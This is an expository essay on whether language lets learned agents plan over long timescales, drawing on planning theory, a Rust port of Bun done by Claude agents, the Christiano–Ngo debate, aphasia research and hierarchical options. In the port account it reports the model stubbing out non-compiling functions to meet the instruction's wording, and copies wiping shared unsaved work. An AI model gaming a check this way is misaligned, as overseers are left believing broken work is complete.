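# Language and long-horizon planning in learned agents

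## What planning is, and three ways to measure how far it reaches

Planning means choosing actions in advance so that together they bring about a goal. A traveller plans when she works out which train will get her to the port before her ferry leaves. In artificial intelligence, the STRIPS framework, which represents the world as a set of logical statements, dates from 1971. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) still presents it as standard in AI planning, which develops algorithms that generate a sequence of actions leading from an initial state to a goal.

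Programmers wrote the rules of early planning systems by hand. A learned agent also chooses actions toward a goal, but it acquires its behaviour through training. Many learned agents now run on language models, which can describe in words a goal, its subgoals (intermediate states to reach on the way), and the likely consequences of an action. Can an agent that states its plans in language plan over any span of time, or is there a limit? The answer depends a good deal on how we measure the agent's reach.

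### A language-model agent at work

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in the text so far and produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. The network then runs again with that token added to the text. The model's context window is the maximum amount of text that fits into a pass. Before it answers or acts, a model can work through the problem in intermediate text, called written reasoning or chain of thought. Each token of this reasoning takes another forward pass.

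By itself, a language model only produces text. A language-model agent is a model that runs in a loop. It writes a request for an action, such as opening a file, then software performs the action and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next request. The software around the model is called the harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, counts the control loop, tools, reading and writing notes, and error recovery as parts of the harness, and reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

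*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using language-model agents to move a large program from one programming language to another. Bun, which runs and packages JavaScript code, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner had Claude, the language model made by his employer, Anthropic, port all of it to Rust over 11 days. Up to 64 copies of the model ran at once. In each loop, one copy did a job from a to-do list, two more looked for faults in the result, and another applied the corrections. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

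### Plans and their execution

Much of the plan for the port existed before any of the new code. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how patterns in Zig should map onto patterns in Rust, and the model wrote the outcome into a guide. Another file recorded how long the memory for each of the program's data fields should stay in use. A trial on 3 of the 1,448 files followed.

Execution means carrying out the steps a plan has set, and it can fail even when the plan is sound. About two minutes into the full run, several copies of the model spoiled one another's work by issuing commands that set aside or wiped unsaved changes in a shared folder, though nothing was wrong with the translation guide. A later fault lay in the instructions, which told the model to get every part of the program to compile. The model replaced functions that would not compile with empty stubs, which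 followed the wording of the instructions but defeated their purpose.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gives a stricter account, using the model of classical planning. A planning task consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a function γ that gives the state resulting from an action, an initial state *s*₀ and a set of goal states *G*. The function is partial, meaning that some actions are impossible in some states. A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ. It is executable if each action is possible in the state produced by the previous one, and valid if it is executable and its last state is in *G*. In the port, the states are versions of the code, the actions are edits and commands, and the goal states are those in which the Rust version passes Bun's whole test suite. Under this definition, a run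 that reaches the goal through a forbidden action is not a valid plan.

An agent can keep planning after it starts to act. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues distinguish offline planning, where the system returns a complete plan from a description of the task, from online planning, where it alternates between acting and observing. In online planning, some actions only inspect the world and others change it. The port needed both kinds of planning. No initial plan could have listed the roughly 16,000 compiler errors that appeared once the code was in place, so the agents ran the compiler, saved the errors to files and used them as the next to-do list. Chen and colleagues find that researchers favour full plans where the environment is predictable enough for the initial plan to stay valid, and have moved toward alternating between planning and acting as tasks became more open-ended.

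### Verbal, formal and latent plans

Sumner's translation guide is a verbal plan, written in ordinary language that a person or a model can read and follow. Language can describe nearly anything, but it leaves gaps. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that models' verbal plans often omit implicit requirements or specify low-level details that may turn out to be false. The stubbed functions look like a case of omission, since the instruction to make the code compile didn't state the implicit requirement that the functions still do their job.

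A formal-symbolic plan is written in a notation with exact rules, or in computer code. The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which lists for every action the conditions that must hold beforehand and the effects. A program can check such plans, although the gain in quality may be modest. In the same study of web agents, 67.7% of the steps in PDDL plans matched steps that people had written for the task, against 60.6% for verbal plans. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out, in discussing robots, that a plan translated from language into formal notation is checkable only to the extent that the translation and the model of the domain both fit the physical environment. For example, a checker could approve a route through a warehouse door that has been bricked up since the model was made.

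Latent planning takes place in a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It leaves no text, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour or from measurements inside the network. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, infer it using a star graph, in which several branches of equal length run out from a central point. The model receives the graph and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first point on the path from the centre to that end point in a single forward pass. Because all branches look alike near the centre, the model has to trace the connection between the end point and the centre internally to do better than guess.

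### Time span, task length and planning depth

The time span of a plan is the calendar time between its first action and its goal. This differs from the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which is how long people need for the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the number of actions that a task requires. Chen and colleagues call this the task's horizon and treat it as a property of the task and its environment, whatever system attempts it.

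Planning depth is the number of dependent steps that a planner must work out before it can choose the first action correctly. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the concept has no unique definition and choose one that suits their experiment. Their participants drew a path through a grid to collect "gems" without crossing any point twice. A puzzle had depth 1 if always heading for the nearest gem led to a solution. In a puzzle of depth 5, that approach led to a dead end, as did any plan that included fewer than five gems. The 65 people in the analysis tended to begin with a plan just as deep as the puzzle required.

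The star graph shows depth almost in isolation. Lengthening the branches adds steps to trace, but there is still only one real choice, because the first step determines the rest of the path. Adding branches makes the problem broader without making it deeper.

Three cases show how far the measures can come apart.

| Case | Time span | Task length | Planning depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension plan | 40 years | a few decisions | about one step |
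| Chess combination | minutes | about a dozen moves | nearly every move |
| Tower of Hanoi, 20 disks | 12 days at one move a second | 1,048,575 moves | one step, given the rule |

Someone who saves for a pension picks a fund, sets up a monthly payment and perhaps reviews both every few years. Over forty years, the bank makes 480 payments. To choose the amount, the saver needs one formula: a payment *c* each month at monthly interest *r* grows after *n* months to *c*((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1)/*r*. With 200 a month at 0.3%, forty years give about 214,000. For ten or sixty years, only *n* changes. Inflation, illness and new tax law may change the result, but the saver cannot remove that uncertainty by thinking more steps ahead.

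A chess combination is a forced series of moves, often beginning with a sacrifice that looks like a blunder unless the rest works. Players judge it by lookahead, which means simulating what follows from an action. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* breaks this into generating candidate moves, imagining the opponent's replies and one's own answers, evaluating the resulting positions, and then choosing. Kasparov (1999), in *My Best Chess Game*, recalls giving up a rook against Veselin Topalov when he had seen only a draw and a chance to keep attacking. During the fifteen minutes or so that Topalov spent on his reply, Kasparov saw the whole winning line, but also saw that Topalov could ruin it immediately with one king move. Topalov took the rook instead and lost. The episode shows why looking far ahead takes so much work: a single early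 reply can refute a long line, so the player has to examine the side branches too.

Combinations of this kind are about as deep as human planning gets at the board. Winter's *Long Calculation* collects the documented cases, including Emanuel Lasker's statement after an 1899 game that at move 37 he had already seen his bishop move at move 46. Alexander Alekhine called a combination of 12 moves very rare. These are players' own reports and annotations, and players have some reason to exaggerate how far ahead they saw. The research that Eluchans and colleagues review gives lower figures for top players, an average of 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead and a maximum of 6.8 to 9.1, though one study put the average for grandmasters at 13.8.

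Shojaee, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi and measured difficulty by the number of moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for twenty disks, but a child could make every one of them correctly by following a simple rule. For twenty disks, the smallest disk moves one peg to the right on odd-numbered turns, going from the last peg round to the first. On even-numbered turns, only one move that leaves the smallest disk alone is legal. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, uses the puzzle to object to measuring difficulty by the number of moves, and contrasts it with Blocks World, the task of restacking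 blocks into a given arrangement. Blocks World solutions are far shorter, but no known method for finding the shortest one stays fast as the number of blocks grows.

The depth of the Hanoi puzzle depends on which rules the planner has. With the rule above, the first move takes one step of thought. Without it, a planner can reason backwards: the largest disk must go to the third peg, so the nineteen above it must first gather on the second, so the eighteen above those must first go to the third, and after twenty such steps the planner reaches the smallest disk. A planner that can only try out moves must look 1,048,575 moves ahead. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2002) reports that planning programs that explored combinations of moves tended to fail beyond 15 disks on the personal computers of the time, even though a procedure of a few lines generates the solution for any number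 of disks. A figure for planning depth therefore means little unless it is reported with the rules the planner already has.

The port of Bun was a long task. It lasted 11 days and took 6,502 commits (saved sets of changes), many of which bundled many separate actions. It was probably shallow for most of its length, because the guide had made translating each file a nearly independent job. The deep part seems to have been dividing the program into about 100 separately compiled units that could not depend on each other in a circle, because where one piece of code goes constrains where others can go. Sumner's first attempt at the division was insufficient, and he had agents work out and write down where the entangled code should go before other agents moved any of it.

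### Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish long tasks from long context windows and long-term memory, which discussions of agents often conflate. A long task requires many decisions or actions. A long context window lets a model process many tokens in one forward pass. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, which keeps information from one step or session available at a later one, whether in the context, in an external store or in the network's weights (the numbers set by training).

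None of these guarantees another. An agent with a short context window can finish a long task if its harness keeps summarising or discarding earlier material, though it may lose a detail that matters later. A model with a very large window has effectively no long-term memory if every session starts from nothing. An assistant that stores a user's preferences between brief, unrelated chats has long-term memory but never carries out a long task.

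Sumner's agents consumed 5.9 billion tokens of fresh input during the port, spread over many context windows that he deliberately kept separate. A reviewing copy of the model was given the changes but not the reasoning behind them, on the theory that whoever writes code is biased toward accepting it. Information that had to last was stored in files that every copy could open.

### What "any timescale" could mean

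The claim that an agent can plan over arbitrary timescales is easy to satisfy if we measure only time span. A model that can write "by 2066" can state a goal forty years away, and, as with the pension, a more distant goal doesn't necessarily require more steps. Whether the plan is good depends on how well anyone can predict conditions in 2066.

For task length, the claim requires a description that stays short as the number of actions grows, and execution that stays reliable throughout. The Tower of Hanoi rule is such a description. It is the same for 20 disks as for 64, and an odd number of disks only reverses the direction in which the smallest disk moves. Following the rule for 64 disks, at one move a second, would take about 585 billion years.

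The claim is most demanding when it is about planning depth. The agent would have to work through any number of dependent steps before its first action, even in problems with no known shortcut like the Hanoi rule. No finite system can do this in a limited time. A more reasonable version is that the depth an agent can handle keeps rising with more computation, with no fixed ceiling. Experiments can test this by adding steps to a problem until the agent fails.

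## The argument that words let an agent plan over any span of time

A learned agent that can write down a distant goal can also write steps toward it, and the argument that words are enough for planning at any timescale starts from there. It has five premises:

1. A short phrase can name a course of action of any length.
2. Such phrases can contain one another, so long plans stay short.
3. Writing out reasoning supplies as much computation as deep planning needs.
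4. Skill learned on short tasks carries over to long ones.
5. An agent can carry out and remember a long plan reliably.

If all five hold, a learned agent that can state goals, subgoals and consequences in words or formal symbols can plan over any span of time.

Premise 1 deals with time span. "Run the bakery until the lease ends" covers years of work in seven words. Premise 2 deals with task length. The baker can divide those years into seasons, the seasons into weeks and the weeks into mornings, and needs full detail only for this morning. Premise 3 deals with planning depth. Deciding whether to sign the lease may depend on a long chain of consequences, which the first two premises don't help much with, but a model can write as many intermediate steps as the decision takes. Premise 4 explains how a *learned* agent could acquire the ability to plan this way, given that nobody can run thousands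 of ten-year training tasks. Premise 5 deals with carrying out the plan, which here includes baking the bread.

The argument can fail in part. If premise 3 is false, an agent could still make long, shallow plans such as the pension. If premise 4 is false, it would have the words for long plans but not the skill to make them. If premise 5 is false, it would write good plans and then lose track of them.

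### Christiano and Ngo on longer horizons

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo, argued about premise 4 in the comments on Ngo's post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, though they mainly discussed what goals AI systems would end up with. Christiano had described a future in which AI pursues whatever is easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, at the expense of what people want. Ngo replied that trial and error is very difficult on real tasks that take years to produce results. He expected developers to teach reasoning on tasks with quick feedback and then transfer it to slow ones. He therefore accepted that skill would carry over, but doubted that a bias toward easily measured goals would too.

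Christiano answered with several ways in which a system that plans over 100 days might come to plan over 10,000, or about 27 years:

- It acquires money and other flexible influence today, and tomorrow follows its policy for the remaining 99 days, or 9,999.
- It applies a short-term predictor over more and more steps.
- It works out by deduction which actions are good over the longer period, since deduction seems to extend well from familiar facts to very different ones.
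- Having learned to group seconds into minutes, minutes into hours, hours into days and days into weeks, it groups weeks into months and months into years in the same way.

He added that training on gradually longer tasks, from 3 seconds to 30 seconds to 5 minutes, would eliminate ways of reasoning that don't work over longer times. Words matter less in this list than in the five-premise argument. Deduction and grouping are easy to do in words, but repeated prediction works just as well on images, so the list supports premise 4 better than it supports any special role for language.

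Ngo objected that a longer version of a task is usually a different task. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little in common with reducing it over ten years. Adding to someone's knowledge in ten minutes means telling them things, while over a year it might mean doing original research. Short tasks therefore fall far short of specifying what a system should do on long ones. Ngo thought that following instructions would transfer better, because developers can supply enough varied examples to establish what "follow instructions" means. Of the approaches in the exchange, this one relies most on language, since the instruction itself states the distant goal.

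Christiano agreed that making money over 100 minutes differs from making it over a year. But he argued that the 100-minute version is nearly useless, so developers will push toward horizons at which an agent has to prepare for the future, and that tasks at those horizons do resemble still longer ones. Training that covers everything from one second to one month spans six orders of magnitude, and extending it to two years adds roughly one more. He also thought it realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans.

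A two-year trial takes 24 times as long as a one-month trial, so an agent gains experience of the longer task far more slowly. Counting in orders of magnitude makes this last step look small. Historical records would help, but they show what happened to other people's plans, not what the agent's own plan would have led to. Christiano himself called this kind of generalisation a wide-open empirical question and didn't want safety methods to rely on it. The relevant training experiments came later.

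### Ten years in nine levels

Christiano's idea of grouping can be used to calculate how many levels of units a planner needs. If the planner groups seconds into tens, tens into hundreds, and so on, a span of *T* seconds needs ⌊log₁₀ *T*⌋ + 1 levels, where the brackets mean rounding down. Ten years contain about 315 million seconds, and the logarithm of that number is 8.5, so a ten-year plan needs nine levels. The ninth unit is 100 million seconds, or a little over three years. A century needs ten levels. Extending a plan from 100 days to 10,000 raises the number of levels from seven to nine.

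The plan the agent has to keep track of is also short. Four top-level entries cover the decade. The agent expands only the current one into ten smaller entries, expands the first of those into ten more, and continues down to single seconds. This takes 4 + 8 × 10 = 84 phrases, whereas a list of every second would take 315 million.

The saving depends on leaving nearly everything unopened. An entry for the fourth year might read "get planning permission", and the planner has to trust that some sequence of actions will achieve it. If the council never grants permission on that street, the 84 phrases are still well formed and the plan still fails. (Subgoals also make the search for a plan cheaper, but on the same condition.)

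Ngo's objection applies here too. An agent can split a unit into ten parts and order them the same way at every level, but it needs different knowledge at each level to judge what fits into a part. Someone who knows how long it takes to boil an egg may not know how long it takes to train a surgeon. Text helps a language model somewhat, because it can describe long processes briefly. A model can read the forty-year history of a company in a few thousand tokens, whereas a robot that learned only from its own experience would need forty years to observe it.

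### Whether planning requires words

The five premises, if true, show that words are sufficient for planning at any timescale. The argument doesn't depend on the stronger thesis that words are necessary, so that an agent without them couldn't plan far ahead at all. The two theses are easy to confuse, perhaps because so much of our own planning seems to happen in inner speech.

The best evidence against the claim that planning requires language comes from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by a stroke or other brain damage. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review cases of people who have lost much of their ability with both words and grammar but can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, find their way around and perform executive planning. The original researchers had tested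 these patients carefully to establish that the damage affected language itself and not only hearing or speech. In one task described by The New York Times (2024), people with aphasia who are shown 123 and 321 recognise that 456 should lead to 654. Most such tests are short, so they may be weak evidence about planning for next year. MIT's *Separating logic and language* mentions people with aphasia who play chess and manage the family's finances, which comes closer to planning over a long time span.

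Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. Researchers locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during language with activity during a control task that looks or sounds similar. They then scan the person working on other problems. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language areas show little activity when people do mathematics, formal logic or demanding memory tasks, or even when they read computer code.

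One objection is that these patients had language for most of their lives before they lost it, so language might be needed to build the ability to plan during childhood, but not afterward. Fedorenko and colleagues respond by pointing to deaf children whose parents don't sign, some of whom grow up for years with little or no language. The deprivation harms them, and some aspects of their reasoning develop late, but they can still learn mathematics and work out chains of cause and effect. This is enough evidence against the claim that language is strictly necessary, though language may still help a great deal.

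Another reply is that symbols need not be words. The numeral "9" is a symbol but not an English word, and Fedorenko and colleagues note that mathematical reasoning survives severe aphasia. They list it as an open question whether human thought relies on symbols at all. The five-premise argument covers formal symbols as well as words, so a patient who plans in some inner notation would not be a counterexample to the claim that planning needs symbols.

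The same review also reports that some people with brain damage or genetic disorders speak well but reason poorly, so fluent language isn't enough for good reasoning. This doesn't refute the argument, because premises 3 to 5 also require computation, skill and reliable execution. But the finding is a good reason not to judge an agent's planning by how well its plans read.

In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) replies that only AI systems with extensive training on language reason well across many domains, and he attributes this to compression. Half a minute of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. Language keeps the facts that people care about and drops the rest, which leaves far fewer possible continuations to consider. Rothschild leaves open how far language shapes human thought. His argument supports the view that words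 are the most practical medium for the machines built so far, but it doesn't show that they are necessary.

### Two planners

A woman who forgets everything at the end of each hour could still follow a ten-year plan to build a house if she kept a notebook. She would start each of the 87,660 hours with no memory of making the plan. At 250 words a minute, reading 15,000 words of notes would take the whole hour and leave no time to build. She would therefore need to find her place within a few minutes, using one page each for the decade, the year, the month and the day. Language-model agents do something similar when they pick up work from files, as the agents that ported Bun did.

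Her weak point is the handover, because a note can mislead her. If one note in 10,000 does, she will write about nine misleading notes in the ten years, and she can catch them only by checking the notebook against the house. She also needs dates in the notebook and a clock on the wall, or she can't tell whether the note "concrete still wet" is an hour old or a month old.

A man with a normal memory who cannot predict next month could still write a ten-year plan in ten sentences, from learning to cook to selling a chain of restaurants. The plan is short and each sentence can be broken into smaller steps, so premises 1 and 2 hold. But if each sentence has an 80% chance of coming true when the earlier ones have, the whole plan has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the man has no way of knowing these odds.

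Prediction errors tend to grow over longer time spans, partly because rare events have more chances to happen. A disaster with a 1% chance each month probably won't happen during a one-month plan, but it has a 70% chance of happening at least once in ten years. An agent that learned only from month-long tasks would have seen it in about one task in a hundred.

Still, some things about the distant future are easier to predict than some things about next month. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next month, but July 2036 will almost certainly be warmer there than January 2036. The man could rewrite his plan around what he does know by keeping six months' expenses in the bank, signing no long lease, and reviewing everything monthly. This resembles Christiano's suggestion to acquire flexible resources and plan again tomorrow. It works less well when the goal requires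 an early, irreversible choice, such as which trees to plant for timber.

### Words for time without a clock

Language models have the same problem as the woman without a clock. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses "temporal blindness" to mean an agent's failure to account for the real time that passes between messages. An agent may repeat a stock price that it looked up hours ago, or look up the radius of the Earth twice. The researchers built conversations in 76 scenarios, varied the time before the user's last question, and asked people whether the agent should check again or answer directly. They then scored 18 models on how well they matched these judgments, with 50% equivalent to guessing. Without timestamps the best model scored just above 55%, and with timestamps none got past 65%. Most models responded to timestamps by checking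 more often, even when people thought it pointless.

Models also misjudge their own speed. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how long they would take on 68 tasks. The median estimate from GPT-5 was about six times the true duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two smaller models tended to underestimate, and their estimates had no significant relation to the actual times. Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have read how long tasks take people but have no access to their own speed or to elapsed time. Consistent with this, *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) found that models reproduce human illusions about duration from written stories, generally more strongly than human readers do.

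An agent that can't track elapsed time can fail at a task it is otherwise good at. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested pairs of GPT-5.1 agents that had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer. Agents that were told the time limit only at the start reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations. When each message also gave the remaining time, the figure rose to 32%. With a limit on turns instead of minutes, it was 98% or higher, which shows that the agents could negotiate and could keep to a limit they were able to count.

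A harness can supply a clock, just as the notebook can carry dates, but the 32% suggests that a clock alone may not be enough, since the agent also has to act on it. Cheng and colleagues got large gains by training small models on their human judgments. Most of these results come from models that newer ones have replaced, but the problem remains. In *Words to World* (2026), agents built on Codex and Claude Code ran a simulated home. They frequently scheduled actions but still failed to get devices into the required state at later checkpoints, or to bring conditions in the home into the target range by the deadline. An error of a few minutes hardly matters in a ten-year plan, but it does matter whether the agent notices that its information is out of date, and that is a problem for premise 5.

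### LeCun's case for planning without words

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, thinks text is the wrong medium. He argues in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* that language models handle sequences of symbols well but don't understand the physical world, and he cites the lack of domestic robots as evidence. He wants planning to use a world model, which he described at Brown University (2026) as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action.

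LeCun and Rothschild start from the same contrast between text and video. Predicting the next word is manageable, LeCun says in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, while predicting every pixel of the next video frame is not, because most of the detail is unpredictable. Rothschild takes this as a point in favour of language. LeCun's answer is to have the machine learn its own abstract description of the video, one that leaves out the unpredictable detail, and to predict in that. He calls the design JEPA, for Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. In a 2022 paper, which VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* summarises, he proposed stacking such models to plan at several timescales. (He has a separate argument that errors compound as a model writes.)

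In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver, LeCun and colleagues (2026) built a stack of levels, each of which predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below. The top level searches for a series of coarse actions that should end near the goal. Its first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the next level down, and the process repeats until the lowest level produces movements. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, using three levels raised success from 18% to 73% with less computation. The upper levels retained information about the robot's position but not the pose of its legs. This separation appeared only where some features changed much faster than others. On a block-pushing task, the three-level version did badly, probably because it lacked long enough training examples.

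*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a related two-level planner, controlling a real robot arm, succeeded 70% of the time at picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere, against 0% for a single-level planner. The single-level planner fails because the arm has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. A model that took its goals in words succeeded 68% of the time with the cup. With a box, it succeeded only 36% of the time, compared with 60% for the two-level planner.

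These results are further evidence that planning doesn't require words. They also support the idea behind premise 2, since grouping short steps into long ones helped even when nobody named the groups. They don't show that words are insufficient. LeCun's examples of failure are physical, while the agents in the Bun port handled only text. The wordless planners also haven't come near long time spans. The upper level of the robot planner trained on segments of at most four seconds. A stack that doubles its step at each level would need 29 levels to get from one second to ten years, and Zhang and colleagues tried at most four levels.

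The planners that work without language also need an image of the goal. An image can show a cup on a table, but not a pension in 2066 or a promise never to miss a payment. Zhang and colleagues suggest linking the upper levels to language so that people can give goals in words.

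## Naming long courses of action: subgoals and skills

The phrase "fetch wood" has two words whether the wood is behind the house or a day's walk away, so premise 1 is true as far as length goes. But to plan with the phrase, an agent also has to know when it can start fetching wood, how to do it, when to stop, and what the situation will be afterwards, all of which is much harder to learn than the name.

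### Options

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from trial, error and numerical rewards, has a standard way of spelling out what such a name stands for. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an *option* as a course of action with three parts:

- an initiation set *I*, the states in which the agent can start it
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state
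- a termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state

Opening a door is one example of an option. The option can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. Another option can be labeled "fetch wood". It can start whenever the agent has an axe and knows where a tree is. Its policy is to walk to the tree, chop it and carry the wood home, and it stops when the wood is on the pile or night falls. Temporal abstraction means planning with a long sequence of actions like this as a single unit.

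Options can also contain other options, as premise 2 requires. Two options done in sequence form a new option, and an option's policy can choose among other options, so "build a hut" can include "fetch wood" several times. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so a planner can mix single actions with longer options.

To plan with an option, the agent needs a model of its results. The model gives the reward that the agent can expect along the way and, for each state *s*′ in which the option might end, the quantity

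*p*(*s*′) = Σₖ γᵏ *P*(*s*′, *k*)

Here *P*(*s*′, *k*) is the probability that the option ends in *s*′ after *k* steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less. If fetching wood always takes 10 steps and γ is 0.9, the entry for "at the woodpile" is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it takes 20 steps, the entry is about 0.12. Each entry combines where the option leads with how long it takes, so the planner can ignore the steps in between.

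Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the benefit in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent could move one cell at a time, but a third of its moves went in a wrong direction. It also had eight options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's two exits. In repeated rounds, the planner worked outward from the goal, estimating how good each cell was. Correct estimates spread by one cell per round with single moves but room by room with the exit options, which gave the planner a complete and optimal plan after two rounds. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner needed single moves for the last stretch because the exit options alone could never reach it, but it still had good estimates for the whole grid by the fourth round.

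Each additional option gives an agent more to consider, and Sutton and colleagues cite research in which adding options slowed planning. Options also have to be learned, and according to *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options* (2026), standard methods need more and more experience as an agent builds up a hierarchy of skills. The paper proposes predicting what options would do, so that the agent can rule out many of them without trying them.

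### How much search a subgoal saves

Suppose an agent can take 4 possible actions at each step and needs 12 steps to reach its goal, which gives 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible sequences. Now suppose the agent can name 4 subgoals and can reach its goal by achieving three of them in turn, each taking 4 steps. Choosing among 4 subgoals three times gives 4³ = 64 outline plans. The agent then works out the three pieces of its chosen outline separately, with 4⁴ = 256 sequences to consider for each, or 768 altogether. The total is 64 + 768 = 832, about one twenty-thousandth of the original number.

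Nesting reduces the search further. If each item in the plan splits into three smaller ones, and the agent always has four candidates for each place, every split means considering 64 outlines. Three levels of splitting cover 3³ = 27 steps and take 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 splits, or 832 outlines again, although there are 18 quadrillion sequences of 27 actions. The search grows in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially. An agent that opens only the first item at each level, as in the ten-year plan of 84 phrases, considers even fewer outlines before it acts. With splits into three, eighteen levels cover about twelve years, and the agent considers 18 × 64 = 1,152 outlines before its first action.

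These figures hold only if the agent can fill in whichever outline it picks. Planning researchers call this the downward refinement property, meaning that every plan that works at the upper level can be filled in with detailed steps that work at the lower level, without changing the outline. The sum of 832 also requires that the agent can solve each piece independently.

Many ordinary plans don't meet these conditions. Suppose a traveller with 100 euros makes the outline "get to Lyon, sleep there, get home". She plans one step at a time, choosing a fast train for 60 euros and then a room for 40, which leaves nothing for the trip home. With slow trains at 25 euros each way, she could have paid for all three steps, but the outline doesn't specify that the first step must leave money for the third. If the cheapest room cost 60 euros, the outline would be impossible to carry out, and she would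 discover this only by working out the details.

When downward refinement fails, the agent has to go back and try other outlines. In the 12-step example, it might have to work out 4 first pieces, 16 second pieces and 64 third pieces, at 256 sequences each. That makes 21,504 sequences, still far fewer than 16.8 million. Worse, the agent may miss the solution altogether if it settles for the first way it finds of reaching each subgoal and only the slow train would have worked.

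Options avoid this problem if the agent models them correctly. Sutton and colleagues note that a plan made with correct models achieves the value the planner expects, whereas planning with simplified descriptions of states generally doesn't guarantee this. A correct model of taking the fast train would record that the traveller arrives with 40 euros. The phrase "get to Lyon" omits the money, so it covers arriving with or without any. A planner that works in phrases therefore simplifies states as well as actions. Premise 2 is true of plans as text, but whether a short nested plan can work depends on what its phrases omit.

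### Recombining words

A phrase has an advantage over an arbitrary label because its parts mean much the same in other phrases. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) tested how much this helps an agent that pushes coloured objects around a simulated table. An upper network chose an instruction, a lower network tried to follow it for five pushes, and then the upper network chose again. Most early attempts failed, so the training program stored them a second time under instructions that described what the agent had done.

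The researchers compared this agent's lower network with one that received the same instructions in a numerical code. The code preserved all the information in each sentence but not its division into words. In an episode of 100 steps, the network given language completed an average of 21.5 instructions that were not in its training, and the one given the code completed 5.8. In a harder test, training excluded every instruction with the word "red" in its first half. On those instructions, the network given language scored 8.1, the one given the code scored 0.8, and random actions scored 0.2.

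The full system learned all three of the main arranging tasks, such as sorting four objects around a fifth. A learner without levels learned two of them, and two hierarchical methods without language learned none. The network that read language lost about 60% of its performance on the "red" instructions, so it recombined words only imperfectly. Jiang and colleagues also supplied much of the structure themselves, including a program that described each scene and a list of 80 instructions for the upper network to choose from. The courses of action were also short, at five pushes each.

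Recombination also shortens the list of things that an agent has to consider. In a house with 20 objects, the template "move [object] to [object]" covers 380 actions. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, gave 16 language models either a full list of the actions possible at that moment or only the templates, which they call schemas. Each model attempted 100 tasks per environment and had at most 30 turns for each. In ALFWorld, a text-based household with about 35 possible actions at a time, the models scored 33.4 points higher on average with the full list. In SciWorld, where they carry out science experiments and have about 500 possible actions, they scored 8.1 points higher with the templates. Claude 4.0 Sonnet, for example, fell from 87 to 27 in ALFWorld when it had to use templates, but rose from 60.2 to 69.1 in SciWorld. (The average lead in SciWorld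 may be slightly too high. GPT-4.1 and one of the Qwen models have identical scores there in both formats, which looks like a copying error, and without one of them the lead is 7.3 points.)

The two environments differ in more than the number of actions, so Xu and colleagues padded ALFWorld's list with useless actions until it had 1,024 entries. Success fell as the list grew, but templates overtook the list only for models that were fairly good at filling them in. The researchers suspect that training with software tools helped these models, since calling a tool also means filling in blanks. Newer models have had more of that training, so the point at which templates overtake the list has probably moved. The study is good evidence that words can name many actions compactly, but weaker evidence about naming long ones, because its actions were single steps.

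### Language models as a source of subgoals

In the arithmetic, the agent already had four useful subgoals. In a new environment, it would have to find out which subgoals are worth naming. A language model can suggest some immediately, because it has learned from large numbers of recipes, manuals and other instructions.

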